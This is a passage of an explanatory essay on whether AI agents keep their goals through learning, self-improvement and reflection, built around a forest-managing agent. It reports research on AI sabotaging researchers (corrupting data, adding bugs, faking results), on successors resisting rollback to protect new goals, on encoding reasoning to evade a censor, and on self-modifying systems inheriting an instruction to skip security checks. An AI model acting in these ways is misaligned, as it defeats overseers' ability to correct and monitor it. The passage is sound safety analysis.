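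Tegmark also argues that an agent which models the world will come to model itself, and may then subvert the goals it was given. His example is that human genes optimised people to reproduce, yet people who understand this use contraceptives. This argument seems weaker because, as Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences and not to the genetic goal behind them. When they use contraceptives, they are not giving up a goal they had held. A clean agent that consults U in every decision has no rival preferences to side with. A messy agent might have some, if its makers meant it to care about the forest but trained it to like straight rows. It would then have no reason to prefer the goal they intended, but it would never have had that goal.

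According to Tegmark, the only goals people can now program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are about physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, and he knows of none that are desirable. The forest agent could maximise the mass of carbon above ground, for example, but a stack of logs would count as much as living trees with the same carbon. Even that guarantee seems to hold only if present-day physics survives, since a new theory could redefine the quantities too.

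### How people cope

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades the robot's world model to one based on particle physics. Its utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies something else.

Dai thinks people have a model much like the robot's. They divide the world into themselves, other people and inert matter, and treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Physics has none of these categories, but people who learn it still function. He suggests that they keep their everyday model and its values, and add rules for consulting physics in limited circumstances, so a physicist with a toothache doesn't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts this will keep working if people someday exist in a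 huge number of copies or merge into group minds, because the everyday model may then no longer show who counts as oneself.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, instead thinks human minds withstand new world models because they hold many perspectives at once, including some absorbed from other people through empathy. He also thinks values and models can mix in humans, so this resilience may come with some drift in values.

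The entry *ontological crisis* on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai disagrees, because a world without gods looks much like the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter replied that this depends on how the believer ranked her values. If God's displeasure outweighed everything else, she is left with only the considerations she had always ignored. The woman who was thinking of taking a course on her scriptures might therefore lose most of her goals while changing very little of her model of the world.

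### Refusing to learn

An agent could avoid these problems by keeping its old model, as the forest agent could by not digging any further. But the disease spreads through the shared roots, so an agent that sees each stem as a separate tree won't understand why distant stems fall ill together.

Suppose the valley has 10,000 trees by the old count, including the 4,000 aspens. If the agent doesn't investigate, it expects to lose 3,500 aspens and keep 6,500 trees. If it does, it expects to find a way to save most of them and keep 9,000. But there is a probability k that its new understanding will leave it with a badly translated goal, and that it will then manage the valley in a way that is worth nothing by its present goal. It should investigate if

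9,000(1 − k) > 6,500, or k < 0.28

Good's theorem can't show that the agent should learn for every value of k, because it assumes that the agent's utility function still applies, unchanged, to whatever the agent learns. So refusing to learn can be the right choice, but here it leaves 2,500 fewer trees.

An agent with a wide range of long-term goals will usually pay something of this kind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the real probability that a given action leads from one state to another. They prove that an observer can work out P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

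√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A competent agent must therefore have learned an accurate model, and the longer its goals, the more accurate the model has to be. Suppose a seedling has a 50% chance of surviving its first winter, but an agent that stopped learning acts as if the chance were 70%. An error of 0.2 is possible only if (n − 1)(1 − δ) is at most 12.5, where n is the number of steps in the goal and 1 − δ is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent guarantees. So this agent cannot guarantee even half the best possible success rate on goals longer than 26 steps.

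The theorem has exceptions. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model, and imperfect agents can stay ignorant of rare events. The proof also assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change, and an agent that is competent at many goals, so an agent with one narrow goal might need to know less. The forest agent plans over decades, so the exception for short-sighted agents is unlikely to apply to it.

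Gillis goes further and argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to value drift. A paperclip maximiser that held firmly to its goal would be unable to do the radical inquiry such science requires. But an accurate model does not have to replace the old concepts. The forest agent could add a rule that aspens growing close together infect each other, and go on counting stems. Gillis's argument works only if an agent can't make discoveries while still valuing things in its old terms.

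An agent that refuses to learn is safe from drift caused by new concepts, but it also keeps any mistakes in its goal. If its goal is to save souls, for example, it will keep trying to do so indefinitely, even if souls don't exist.

### Valuing in the old model and predicting in the new one

The agent could use the new model to predict what will happen and the old one to judge how good that outcome is, as Dai thinks people do. It would then lose little ability to predict, but it would still need a rule for determining the old model's states from the new model, such as φ. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* makes the related point that if a utility function defined over the whole world concerns high-level things, it also has to compute where those things are.

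The agent also can't care about any distinction the old model lacks, because two new states that correspond to the same old state get the same score. If the forest agent learned that some mixed woods share water through their roots and others don't, it would have to value both kinds equally. It would therefore give up the gains from value refinement.

The agent's behaviour can change even though its utility function doesn't. Suppose that, before the disease has killed any aspens, it can replace them all with 1,500 oaks. Both species grow elsewhere in the valley, so S stays the same. If it reads "tree" as "stem", the aspens count as 4,000 and it keeps them, but if it reads "tree" as "root system", they count as one and it clears them. Inspecting U wouldn't reveal the difference, and the LessWrong entry warns that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong.

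### Accepting a translation

The agent could instead rewrite its goal in the new terms and stop using the old model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes someone who values warmth, learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy, and can then attach the old feeling to the new description. An agent that does the same loses the least ability because it can use its new model for everything, though it first has to work out the translation.

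*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the conditions under which a concept from one model can always be translated into another. The result covers two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but use different concepts to explain how the parts are connected. Translation is guaranteed, whatever concepts the other model uses, if and only if either part alone is enough to determine the concept's value and, given that value, neither part provides any further information about the other. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for a gas in equilibrium, because every sizeable portion of the gas has the same temperature and distant portions are otherwise unrelated. So de Blanc's agent may be able to keep its temperature goal when its new model has no atoms. The number of trees in the valley is not guaranteed to translate, because counting the trees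 in the northern half does not tell the agent how many are in the southern half.

Even an exact translation may not be the right one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that recovers the old description from the new one. Reading "tree" as "stem" would do this for the forest agent, because the number of stems equals its old count. But counting root systems also matches the old count for spruce and oak, and differs only for aspens, where one could say that the old count was a mistake. *Ontological Crises* (2018) remarks that writers usually choose examples where the resolution would seem fairly obvious to people, which is not true of the aspens.

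If the agent picks one of these readings, it is hard to say whether its values have drifted. U doesn't cover root systems, so the agent can't use it to judge the choice. If it chose the reading that gave it the highest score, it could count every seed and sucker as a tree, much like the hedonistic agent's mistake. De Blanc's method does not allow this, because φ depends only on the structure of the two models. For the same reason, the method can't give special weight to the distinctions that the goal depends on, and it blurred the old third square although an agent might have cared about nothing else. An agent that revises how it represents its goal may also drift a little each time, a risk that *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) raises for self-improving agents in general. The agent could keep the old model and check each translation against familiar cases, but the two readings of "tree"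 would differ only on aspens.

De Blanc suggests that the programmers write the utility function for one model they understand, then automatically translate it into a whole family of other models before turning the agent on. Learning that one of these models was correct would then change only the agent's probabilities, and Good's theorem would apply again. But this protects the agent only against discoveries that fit a model in the family, and the forest agent's makers may not have known about aspen roots.

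## Why an agent might decline to become more capable

The forest agent could refuse to dig up its aspens and miss only one piece of knowledge. It could also refuse to become more capable at all, in case the more capable version wanted something else. Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any advanced agent to protect its current goal and to improve itself, because greater ability helps with nearly every goal. These aims conflict if improvement puts the current goal at risk.

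Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the risk would usually outweigh the benefit. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024, first drafted in 2023) argues that an AI deciding whether to build a stronger successor faces the same problem as humans deciding whether to build a strong AI. The usual case for human fear of AI rests on three claims: a highly capable agent can have any goal, most goals give such an agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and it is hard to align a system, meaning to give it the goal one intends. None of these claims depends on who builds the system. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to interfere.

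An agent can have reason to fear an upgrade and still do better by accepting it. Suppose the forest agent can keep 10,000 trees alive by itself and 20,000 after an upgrade, but there is a probability k that the upgraded agent will have some other goal and leave the valley bare. The agent should accept if k is below 0.5, because the expected number of trees after the upgrade, 20,000(1 − k), is then more than 10,000. If the valley has room for only 12,000 trees, the limit falls to about 0.17. Salib's conclusion therefore depends on k being large, and much of his paper argues that it would be.

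### Why copying the goal may not work

Even if an AI can copy its own goal into its successor, which seems to be an advantage over humans, the two may still compete. Salib starts with the objective function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. If the function gives the paper clip AI credit only for clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy will pursue credit for its own clips. The two AIs will then compete for steel, and the successor will be better at it.

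The forest agent avoids this problem because U counts the trees in the valley no matter who planted them. But Salib expects trained systems to have goals that refer to the systems themselves. A system learns little from a reward that arrives whenever anyone in the world makes a paper clip, so its trainers have to reward it for its own actions.

Both AIs could instead serve a single stored copy of the function, so that whatever raises the score for one raises it for the other. Salib thinks this fails too, because a trained AI may not aim to maximize its objective function. It may have learned a different goal that correlated with reward in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. He cites an experiment in which a system earned reward for opening chests with keys. During training, there were always fewer keys than chests. When the experimenters then provided twice as many keys as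 chests, the system collected all the keys before opening the last chest, as if its goal were to collect keys.

The paper clip AI might similarly have learned to want to bend metal into clips. A successor trained on the same function might discover that casting clips is faster and come to want that instead. The successor would make more clips but would be a failure by the first AI's learned goal. The first AI also can't copy its goal into the successor, because a learned goal has no single location in a neural network, the kind of system Salib has in mind, and nobody knows how to read such a goal out of billions of numerical parameters.

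Salib gives several reasons to expect highly capable systems to end up with goals other than the one they were trained to pursue. Many different goals earn the same reward in training, so a system will probably come across one of the others before the intended one. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People can plan a day around getting food, but they can hardly plan one around how many descendants they will have. Developers also discard systems that openly chase the score itself, which favours systems with other goals.

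This argument applies most strongly to agents that acquired their goals through training and would improve through more training. Such an agent is probably messy, in Carlsmith's terms. A clean agent, with its goals U stored in one place, could write a faster planner that consults the same U and would only need to make sure that the planner worked. If it trained its successor instead, it would face Salib's problem, because training on U might produce a successor that wants something close to U but not identical to it.

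An agent could also run many exact copies of itself. Salib answers that copies with self-referring goals would compete, but this doesn't apply to a goal like U. Salib also answers that large groups often behave in ways their members don't want. This does apply to a goal like U, but it also applies to any plan that needs several agents, including plans that leave their abilities unchanged.

### Which ability comes first

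Salib thinks an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on when it gains three abilities. It has to be able to improve itself, to apprehend the risk that an improved version would have other goals, and to align the improved version with its present goals. These can emerge in six orders:

| Order of emergence | What the AI does, according to Salib | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, apprehension, alignment | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
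| Self-improvement, alignment, apprehension | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |
| Apprehension, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| Apprehension, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| Alignment, apprehension, self-improvement | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, apprehension | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |

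The low rating for the order apprehension, alignment, self-improvement looks like a mistake. An AI that developed these capabilities in that order could already align its successors when it first became able to improve itself, so it would have no reason to wait. Salib later groups this order with the others in which alignment comes before self-improvement. An AI declines an improvement out of fear only if it could make the improvement, knows the risk, and can't yet remove that risk, and this happens only when alignment comes last.

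Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for an AI to become able to apprehend the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to solve alignment, because he thinks easier abilities usually come first. To apprehend the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires this understanding and the skill to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment seems harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with a particular goal. Someone looking for a system with that goal would probably find several capable systems without it along the way.

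Salib notes that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 likewise could explain the argument and apply it to AIs building other AIs, but did not seem very good at machine learning research. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

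If he is wrong about the order, he thinks the reason would often be good news. Alignment could come before self-improvement if it were the easier problem, in which case humans would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. Alignment could come before apprehension if systems tended to become aligned without anyone trying, perhaps because any sufficiently capable mind recognizes the same moral facts.

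An agent can understand a risk without acting on it. Many AI researchers can explain why their work might be dangerous and still carry on with it, so GPT-4's ability to state the argument tells us little about what a more capable system would do. The ranking also depends on the improvement being deliberate. A program could make random changes to itself and keep whichever ones raised its score on a test, without representing its own goals at all. Salib grants that systems unaware of their own goals might help humans to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that AI could keep becoming more capable even if deliberate self-improvement levelled off.

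### Faster hardware, rivals and developers

The forest agent would probably be happy to move to a faster computer. A commenter on the forum version of Salib's paper makes this point by imagining being an upload, a human mind running on a computer. The upload would be comfortable with faster processors and more memory, and could probably become much more capable by adding tools such as a calculator or a search engine. It might then be clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe too.

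Salib replied that this seemed right and suggested that his argument should cover only improvements that could lead to unplanned changes in goals. He expects the safer kinds to produce smaller gains. A very large increase in speed might not be safe, since a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the physical world unbearably slow and might come to care about different things. In the paper he adds that an AI would need to do a lot in the physical world to improve its hardware, perhaps even build a chip factory, and that people might notice this.

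But this weakens the comparison with human fear of AI. Humans fear a strong AI because its goals differ from theirs, and they have just as much reason to fear it if its goals stayed the same as it grew stronger. If the paper clip AI becomes ten times faster and still wants only to bend metal, it has lost nothing, but the people around it are in more danger. So the reluctance Salib describes would give humans some protection from upgrades that threaten the AI's own goals, but none from upgrades that don't.

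Another commenter suggested that an AI could make changes in small steps, check each one, and restore a backup if its values had shifted. Salib answered that a successor with new goals would not want to go back. Goal-content integrity would lead it to protect its new goals instead of the original ones. The forest agent could avoid this by leaving an unmodified copy in charge of the backups, but only while the old copy could control the new one, which becomes harder with each upgrade.

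Rivals could also make it riskier to refuse an upgrade. Suppose a logging company's program has an even chance of taking over the valley if the forest agent stays as it is, and a one in ten chance if the agent upgrades. Even if the upgrade adds no trees, the agent should accept when 0.9(1 − k) is more than 0.5, which means k is below about 0.44. Salib compares this to an arms race between AI companies, and thinks AIs could escape it more easily than humans. The first AI able to improve itself would have no rivals that could do the same, and the next few could show each other their plans by sharing their code.

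Salib notes that the other AIs would have to understand the code, which might be difficult. This problem is bigger than he suggests. The AIs in his argument fear their successors mainly because nobody can read a learned goal. If they could read each other's goals well enough to make reliable agreements, they could probably read a successor's goals too, and would have much less to fear from building one.

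Finally, developers can improve an AI regardless of its preferences, and Salib accepts that competition drives them to do so. He predicts a plateau only for AIs that have a say in whether they are improved. He warns that humans could push AI well past human ability on their own, and that the resulting systems would probably learn to align their successors before humans learned to align those systems.

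Salib suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. He presents this partly as good news, since it might stop humans from building something that would destroy them. But an AI that did this would be protecting its own goals, and would interfere just as readily with research meant to correct them.

### Trusting a successor one can't predict

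An agent may be able to prove that some improvements are safe, but only if it can reason about a successor cleverer than itself. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they understood how it searched for moves, so they could be confident that it was trying to win and would play well. Yudkowsky calls the general point Vinge's principle. Likewise, an agent that rewrites itself has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new version will do.

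Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* that standard expected utility theory doesn't describe this kind of reasoning. They illustrate the problem with backward induction, or planning from the last decision to the first. An agent that plans this way can't choose today's action until it has worked out what it will do in every later situation. If the forest agent could do that for its successor, it would not need the successor. They therefore turn to agents that use formal proofs. They don't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs, but consider this the best available model of reasoning about an agent in the abstract.

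Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013. They called an agent design "tiling" if an agent of that design would approve a successor of the same design, which would approve another, like a tile that repeats across a floor. Suppose the forest agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that at least 5,000 trees will survive. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Before building it, the agent has to prove that at least 5,000 trees will survive whatever the successor does.

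The agent knows that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude from this that the action is safe, the agent needs T to prove a statement of the form "if T proves A, then A", where A says that the action leaves 5,000 trees alive. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, T can prove this statement only if it can already prove A. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then A". Any system that can do basic arithmetic contains such a sentence.

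1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". Putting this together with L, it proves A.
2. T can carry out the reasoning of step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
3. If T also proves "if T proves A, then A", it can combine this with step 2 and prove "if T proves L, then A".
4. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 1, T proves A.

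Suppose T could prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. T would then prove that every action is safe, including felling the whole forest. So the agent can't trust its successor's proofs in this general way without making its own proofs worthless.

An agent could give its successor a weaker proof system that it can prove sound because, according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. But if each successor uses a weaker system than the one before, later generations will be able to prove less and less, although the agent wanted them to be more capable. The agent could instead check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives. This avoids the limit because the agent itself proves each action safe, but it can never let the successor act alone.

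#### Reasoning with probabilities

Few agents insist on proof about their successors. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, so an agent that only needs to be fairly sure of its successor may escape the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches first results for agents that maximise expected utility. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

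Demski and colleagues consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself.

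Another version chooses a response to each observation as it arrives, which fits Vinge's principle better but can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it will press red. The agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to avoid such traps, so the proof has to assume that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

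The successor in these results is also no smarter than the agent, because a policy here is a table of responses and self-modification changes entries in the table. The results give conditions under which an agent would leave itself unchanged, whereas the forest agent is deciding whether to accept a version of itself that can find better responses than it can.

### Testing an upgrade before accepting it

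The agent could test each successor and accept it only if it served the agent's goals better than the present version. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no such test can both accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They treat agents as computer programs, which can run for any length of time, and give each program a score for its real performance. The test must always finish and either accept or reject the proposed successor.

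In the forest example, suppose the present agent would let the forest die, so any successor that tends it is an improvement. Someone then proposes a successor that runs a copy of the agent's test for improvements on itself. This successor lets the forest die if the test accepts it and tends the forest if the test rejects it. The test is therefore wrong either way, because it accepts a successor that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A standard theorem about self-referring programs guarantees that such a successor exists for any test. The result holds for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others.

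Relaxing the requirements on the test doesn't help much. A test that only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one also fails, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. A test that uses randomness and has to be right at least two thirds of the time in every case fails too. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write the bad successor, but does not make the test perfect. The theorems don't cover a test that consults a human, because a human's judgment isn't a computation that is certain to finish.

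An agent can avoid every bad upgrade by refusing all upgrades, or get every good one by accepting them all. Until it solves alignment, Salib's cautious AI is much like an agent that refuses them all. A more useful test accepts a successor only with a proof that it is better, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. If the proof system is sound, this test never accepts a bad successor, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones.

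These results concern the worst case, and Moser and colleagues say they do not rule out self-improvement. A perfect test is possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time, and if the test covers only a limited number of proposals, each produced within a fixed time. The test can then run them all. The self-referring successor fails here because it would have to run the whole test inside itself and would run out of time before doing anything useful.

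But the test is then perfect only by the limited score. Suppose the forest agent tends six slopes with a slow method that would make all of them wooded in ten years, and the test counts the wooded slopes after five. The agent scores 0, although all six slopes will end up wooded. Each upgrade uses a faster method on one slope and abandons another. After three upgrades, the score has risen from 0 to 3, and the number of slopes that will end up wooded has fallen from 6 to 3. Each upgrade raised the score, so the test was right to accept it by its own standard. Nobody tried to fool the test, and no program referred to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit. In the valley, a ten-year test would reveal the loss, but the agent would have to delay some of its upgrades.

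Systems that revise themselves already have related problems. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, review cases in which the scores used to accept changes rose while the systems' answers became less correct by outside measures. They also describe an experiment on a program that could rewrite both an AI agent and its own method of improving that agent. The experimenters gave it test tasks involving websites whose security certificates no trusted authority had signed, and the program added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The experiment shows that an upgrade can carry an unwanted habit forward and that better tests later may not remove it. Because the experimenters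 planted the bad tasks, it does not show how often this happens by accident.

A designer can limit the damage by limiting what the system may change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that keeps its main model frozen and modifies only a small add-on and the software around the model. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test with a fixed allowance for error. But such a test can only choose among things the frozen model can already do. Similarly, the forest agent could refine the instructions it gives its drones while leaving its planner and U unchanged. Such changes would pose little risk to the agent, but it would miss the larger gains that a better planner might bring.

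## Reflective stability and self-imposed limits on reflection

An agent that can rewrite itself may keep some of its features and drop others. A feature is reflectively stable if the agent would only build a successor that keeps it. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition, requiring only that the agent approve of some successor that keeps the feature, though it may approve just as readily of one that doesn't.

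The usual example of an agent whose goal is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable is a satisficer, which accepts any result that is good enough. Suppose the forest agent accepts any plan that it expects to leave at least 9,000 trees alive, and otherwise does nothing. It would approve of a successor with the same rule if it expected that successor to keep 9,000 trees alive, so its goal is reflectively consistent. But it would also approve of a successor that maximises the number of trees, since this would keep at least as many alive, so its goal is not reflectively stable. That successor might plant over the villagers' fields. An agent that maximises U would, other things being equal, approve only of successors that also maximise U, so its goal is stable.

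Some agents would replace their own decision theory if they could. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a visible $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both the box and the $1,000, because its choice can't change what is already in the box. But if it could rewrite itself before the predictor studied it, it would become an agent that leaves the $1,000. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent, and note that this is quite a strict standard.

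Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a satisficer may even prefer to lose its limit and become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the change can't lower the expected result unless others punish maximisers. A comment on the post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expect nine before the toss, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser to reach her target.

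Another commenter objected that the target belongs inside Sally's utility function. If a tenth paperclip were worth nothing to her, she would expect 8.5 either way and would have no reason to rewrite herself. The commenter compared Armstrong's satisficer to a man who wants only money and lives under the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was mostly about words. Whether a limit is part of the utility function still matters a good deal for an agent that wants to limit its own reflection, because the agent has a reason to remove a limit that gets in the way of what it wants, but not one that is part of what it wants.

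### Why a goal endorses itself

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it judges its goal by that same goal and finds nothing wrong with it. But it would want to correct a habit of overconfident predictions about biology experiments, because better predictions help with almost any goal. It may never get bored of cheesecakes, because it may not have anything like human boredom.

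Since an agent can endorse any simple goal in this way, its endorsement is no evidence that its makers chose the right one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes cases in which agents with different properties would each want to keep their own. The forest agent's w is an example, because the agent would want to keep its w whether it was 100 or 400. If its makers typed the wrong number, the agent would not discover the mistake by reflecting.

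The more drives a mind has, the less likely it is to endorse all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of curiosity, which is a rough guide to which information is worth having. A clever enough mind can calculate this directly, so unless it also values being curious, it may decide that it no longer needs the impulse and remove it. Suppose training gave the forest agent an urge to inspect every unfamiliar plant. On reflection, it might replace the urge with an estimate of how much each inspection would help the trees, and stop inspecting plants that have no effect on them. The agent would not consider this a loss, although its makers might have preferred the curious version.

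This argument doesn't apply to people in the same way, because people tend to value curiosity for its own sake. Whether a drive survives depends on the mind's other drives. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. An AI might find that a drive to feed users' delusions conflicts with a drive to make things up. It would settle the conflict using its other drives, which need not include kindness or honesty. They offer no experimental evidence, and the argument assumes that the AI does not start out with a preference for human values. If it did, the same reasoning suggests that it would protect that preference.

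### Values that last only if the agent does not look

Two agents can behave alike even if only one has stable values. Suppose one agent manages a forest and plants mixed woods because it maximises a utility function U. It would still do so after any amount of reflection. Another forest manager has a messy set of habits that usually favour mixed woods. If it spent a month thinking about these habits, it would notice that they conflict and end up wanting something else. Unless it does this, its makers may not notice the difference between the two agents.

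James Lucassen's post *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* calls an AI's alignment reflective if its designers intend it to survive the AI's reflection on its values, and unreflective if they don't. Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, since it can withstand more or less reflection before it fails. Lucassen thinks most alignment work aims for unreflective alignment. When people say that training on human feedback made GPT-3 more aligned, they mean that it is friendly more often and harder to provoke into bad behaviour, and they aren't making a claim about what it would value after thinking for a very long time. He also thinks unreflective alignment is probably more promising. Designers who want values that survive reflection can't correct them later, so they have to get them exactly right, whereas designers of an unreflectively aligned AI only have to keep it from thinking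 certain thoughts.

Lucassen uses "reflection on values" to mean looking for cases where one's intuitions conflict and resolving them by refining or abandoning some of those intuitions. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it, and many of them also say that the mechanism shouldn't matter. People who try to resolve this conflict rarely make an exception for just these two cases. They look for a simple principle close to their intuitions, and it may commit them to very different views on many other questions. Lucassen guesses that if someone could force GPT-4 to resolve a thousand conflicts between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, its conclusions would surprise its makers.

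He worries that useful AIs will be drawn into such reflection. An agent must sometimes step back from its current approach to avoid following a bad one to the end, but if it steps back constantly, it will never finish anything. Ideally, it would step back exactly when reviewing its priorities would change what it is doing. But an unreflectively aligned agent would by definition change its aims if it reviewed them, so under this rule it should review them. Since the agent can't know in advance what a review would conclude, it would have to learn signs that one is needed, and the most obvious sign is failure.

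Lucassen is himself unsure about the argument. It depends on four claims: that long tasks require stepping back, that this skill spreads to every kind of task, that it then leads to reflection on values, and that this reflection undoes the alignment. If each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 41%. He also points to people as a counterexample, since they step back from small tasks all the time yet waste years on aims they would give up if they thought about them.

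A commenter replied that most people's life plans are fairly easy and seldom fail, so people seldom have a reason to reconsider them, whereas difficult work such as research often fails completely, so an AI doing it would often reconsider its aims. Lucassen started to answer that his own failures in alignment research had never made him ask whether he should be doing it, then realised that they had. He accepted that the comparison with people was weaker than he had thought, but still expected the basic strategy to work. One could train an AI to be quick to notice recent mistakes but slow to notice those far back in its chain of goals, and someone would have to restart it when it got stuck. The commenter thought such an AI would only ever be moderately good at solving problems, because it would be so bad at noticing its old mistakes.

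If the forest agent's plantings failed ten years in a row, the slow version would keep replanting the same slope, while the quick version would ask what had gone wrong and might then ask why it wanted trees there. The commenter's objection seems right for work this difficult, but not for work that usually succeeds.

Lucassen and three colleagues later tested language models for two risk factors in a 2024 paper also called *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*. The factors were a tendency to step back when a review would change the model's priorities, and unstable preferences. Larger and more capable models showed more of both. This fits the worry, but the tests were preliminary and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. The tests also measured the two factors separately, and did not show a model losing its alignment through reflection.

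### Forbidden questions

An agent that suspects its values would not survive examination could forbid itself to examine them. According to Lucassen, a ban on thoughts can fail because the agent thinks the forbidden thoughts anyway or because the ban damages its other abilities.

He proposes testing for the first failure by asking an AI to find the prime factors of a number while a censor blocks every mention of a factor that isn't prime. To factorise 20, one would normally divide by 2 and write 10, but the censor blocks 10. In his made-up examples, a weak AI writes 12 instead and factorises the wrong number. A stronger one notices that it can't write the numeral, spells out "ten" and gets the right answer. An AI that can do this can invent codes to get around its censor, so nobody could monitor its reasoning closely enough to keep the forbidden thoughts out.

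To illustrate the second failure, he imagines that an evil mastermind rewires him in his sleep to care above all about building a huge mound of dirt. He would get up and start shovelling, but after two days he would ask himself why. The mastermind could prevent this by suppressing his ability to step back. But then he might not stop for water either, and he would die with the mound unfinished.

The forest agent would be censoring itself, so it has to recognise a question in order to avoid it, and it needs some reason to think the answer would be dangerous. If it expects to conclude that forests don't matter, and trusts its future reasoning, then by van Fraassen's principle it should already doubt that they matter, and refusing to consider the question won't restore its confidence.

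Lucassen also suspects that the ban requires an odd combination of abilities. An AI that makes discoveries has to be good at seeing through illusions, including ones nobody anticipated, yet its designers would be relying on it not to see through the one that keeps it aligned.

### Stopping when nothing seems wrong

An agent could instead allow itself any question and set a rule for when to stop reflecting. One rule is to stop when the gain from another round of reflection no longer outweighs the time and effort it takes and the risk it carries, which requires the agent to estimate that risk. Another is to stop at reflective equilibrium, where the agent's principles and particular judgments agree and it no longer wants to change either.

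*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this rule is unsafe because the values being examined also decide when the examination is over. The agent starts from its original values, but the rule doesn't check the result against them. Many sets of values are consistent, including very nasty ones. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile a wish to preserve human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Doing this well is difficult, and they could easily drop one of the two instead. A dropped value is unlikely to return.

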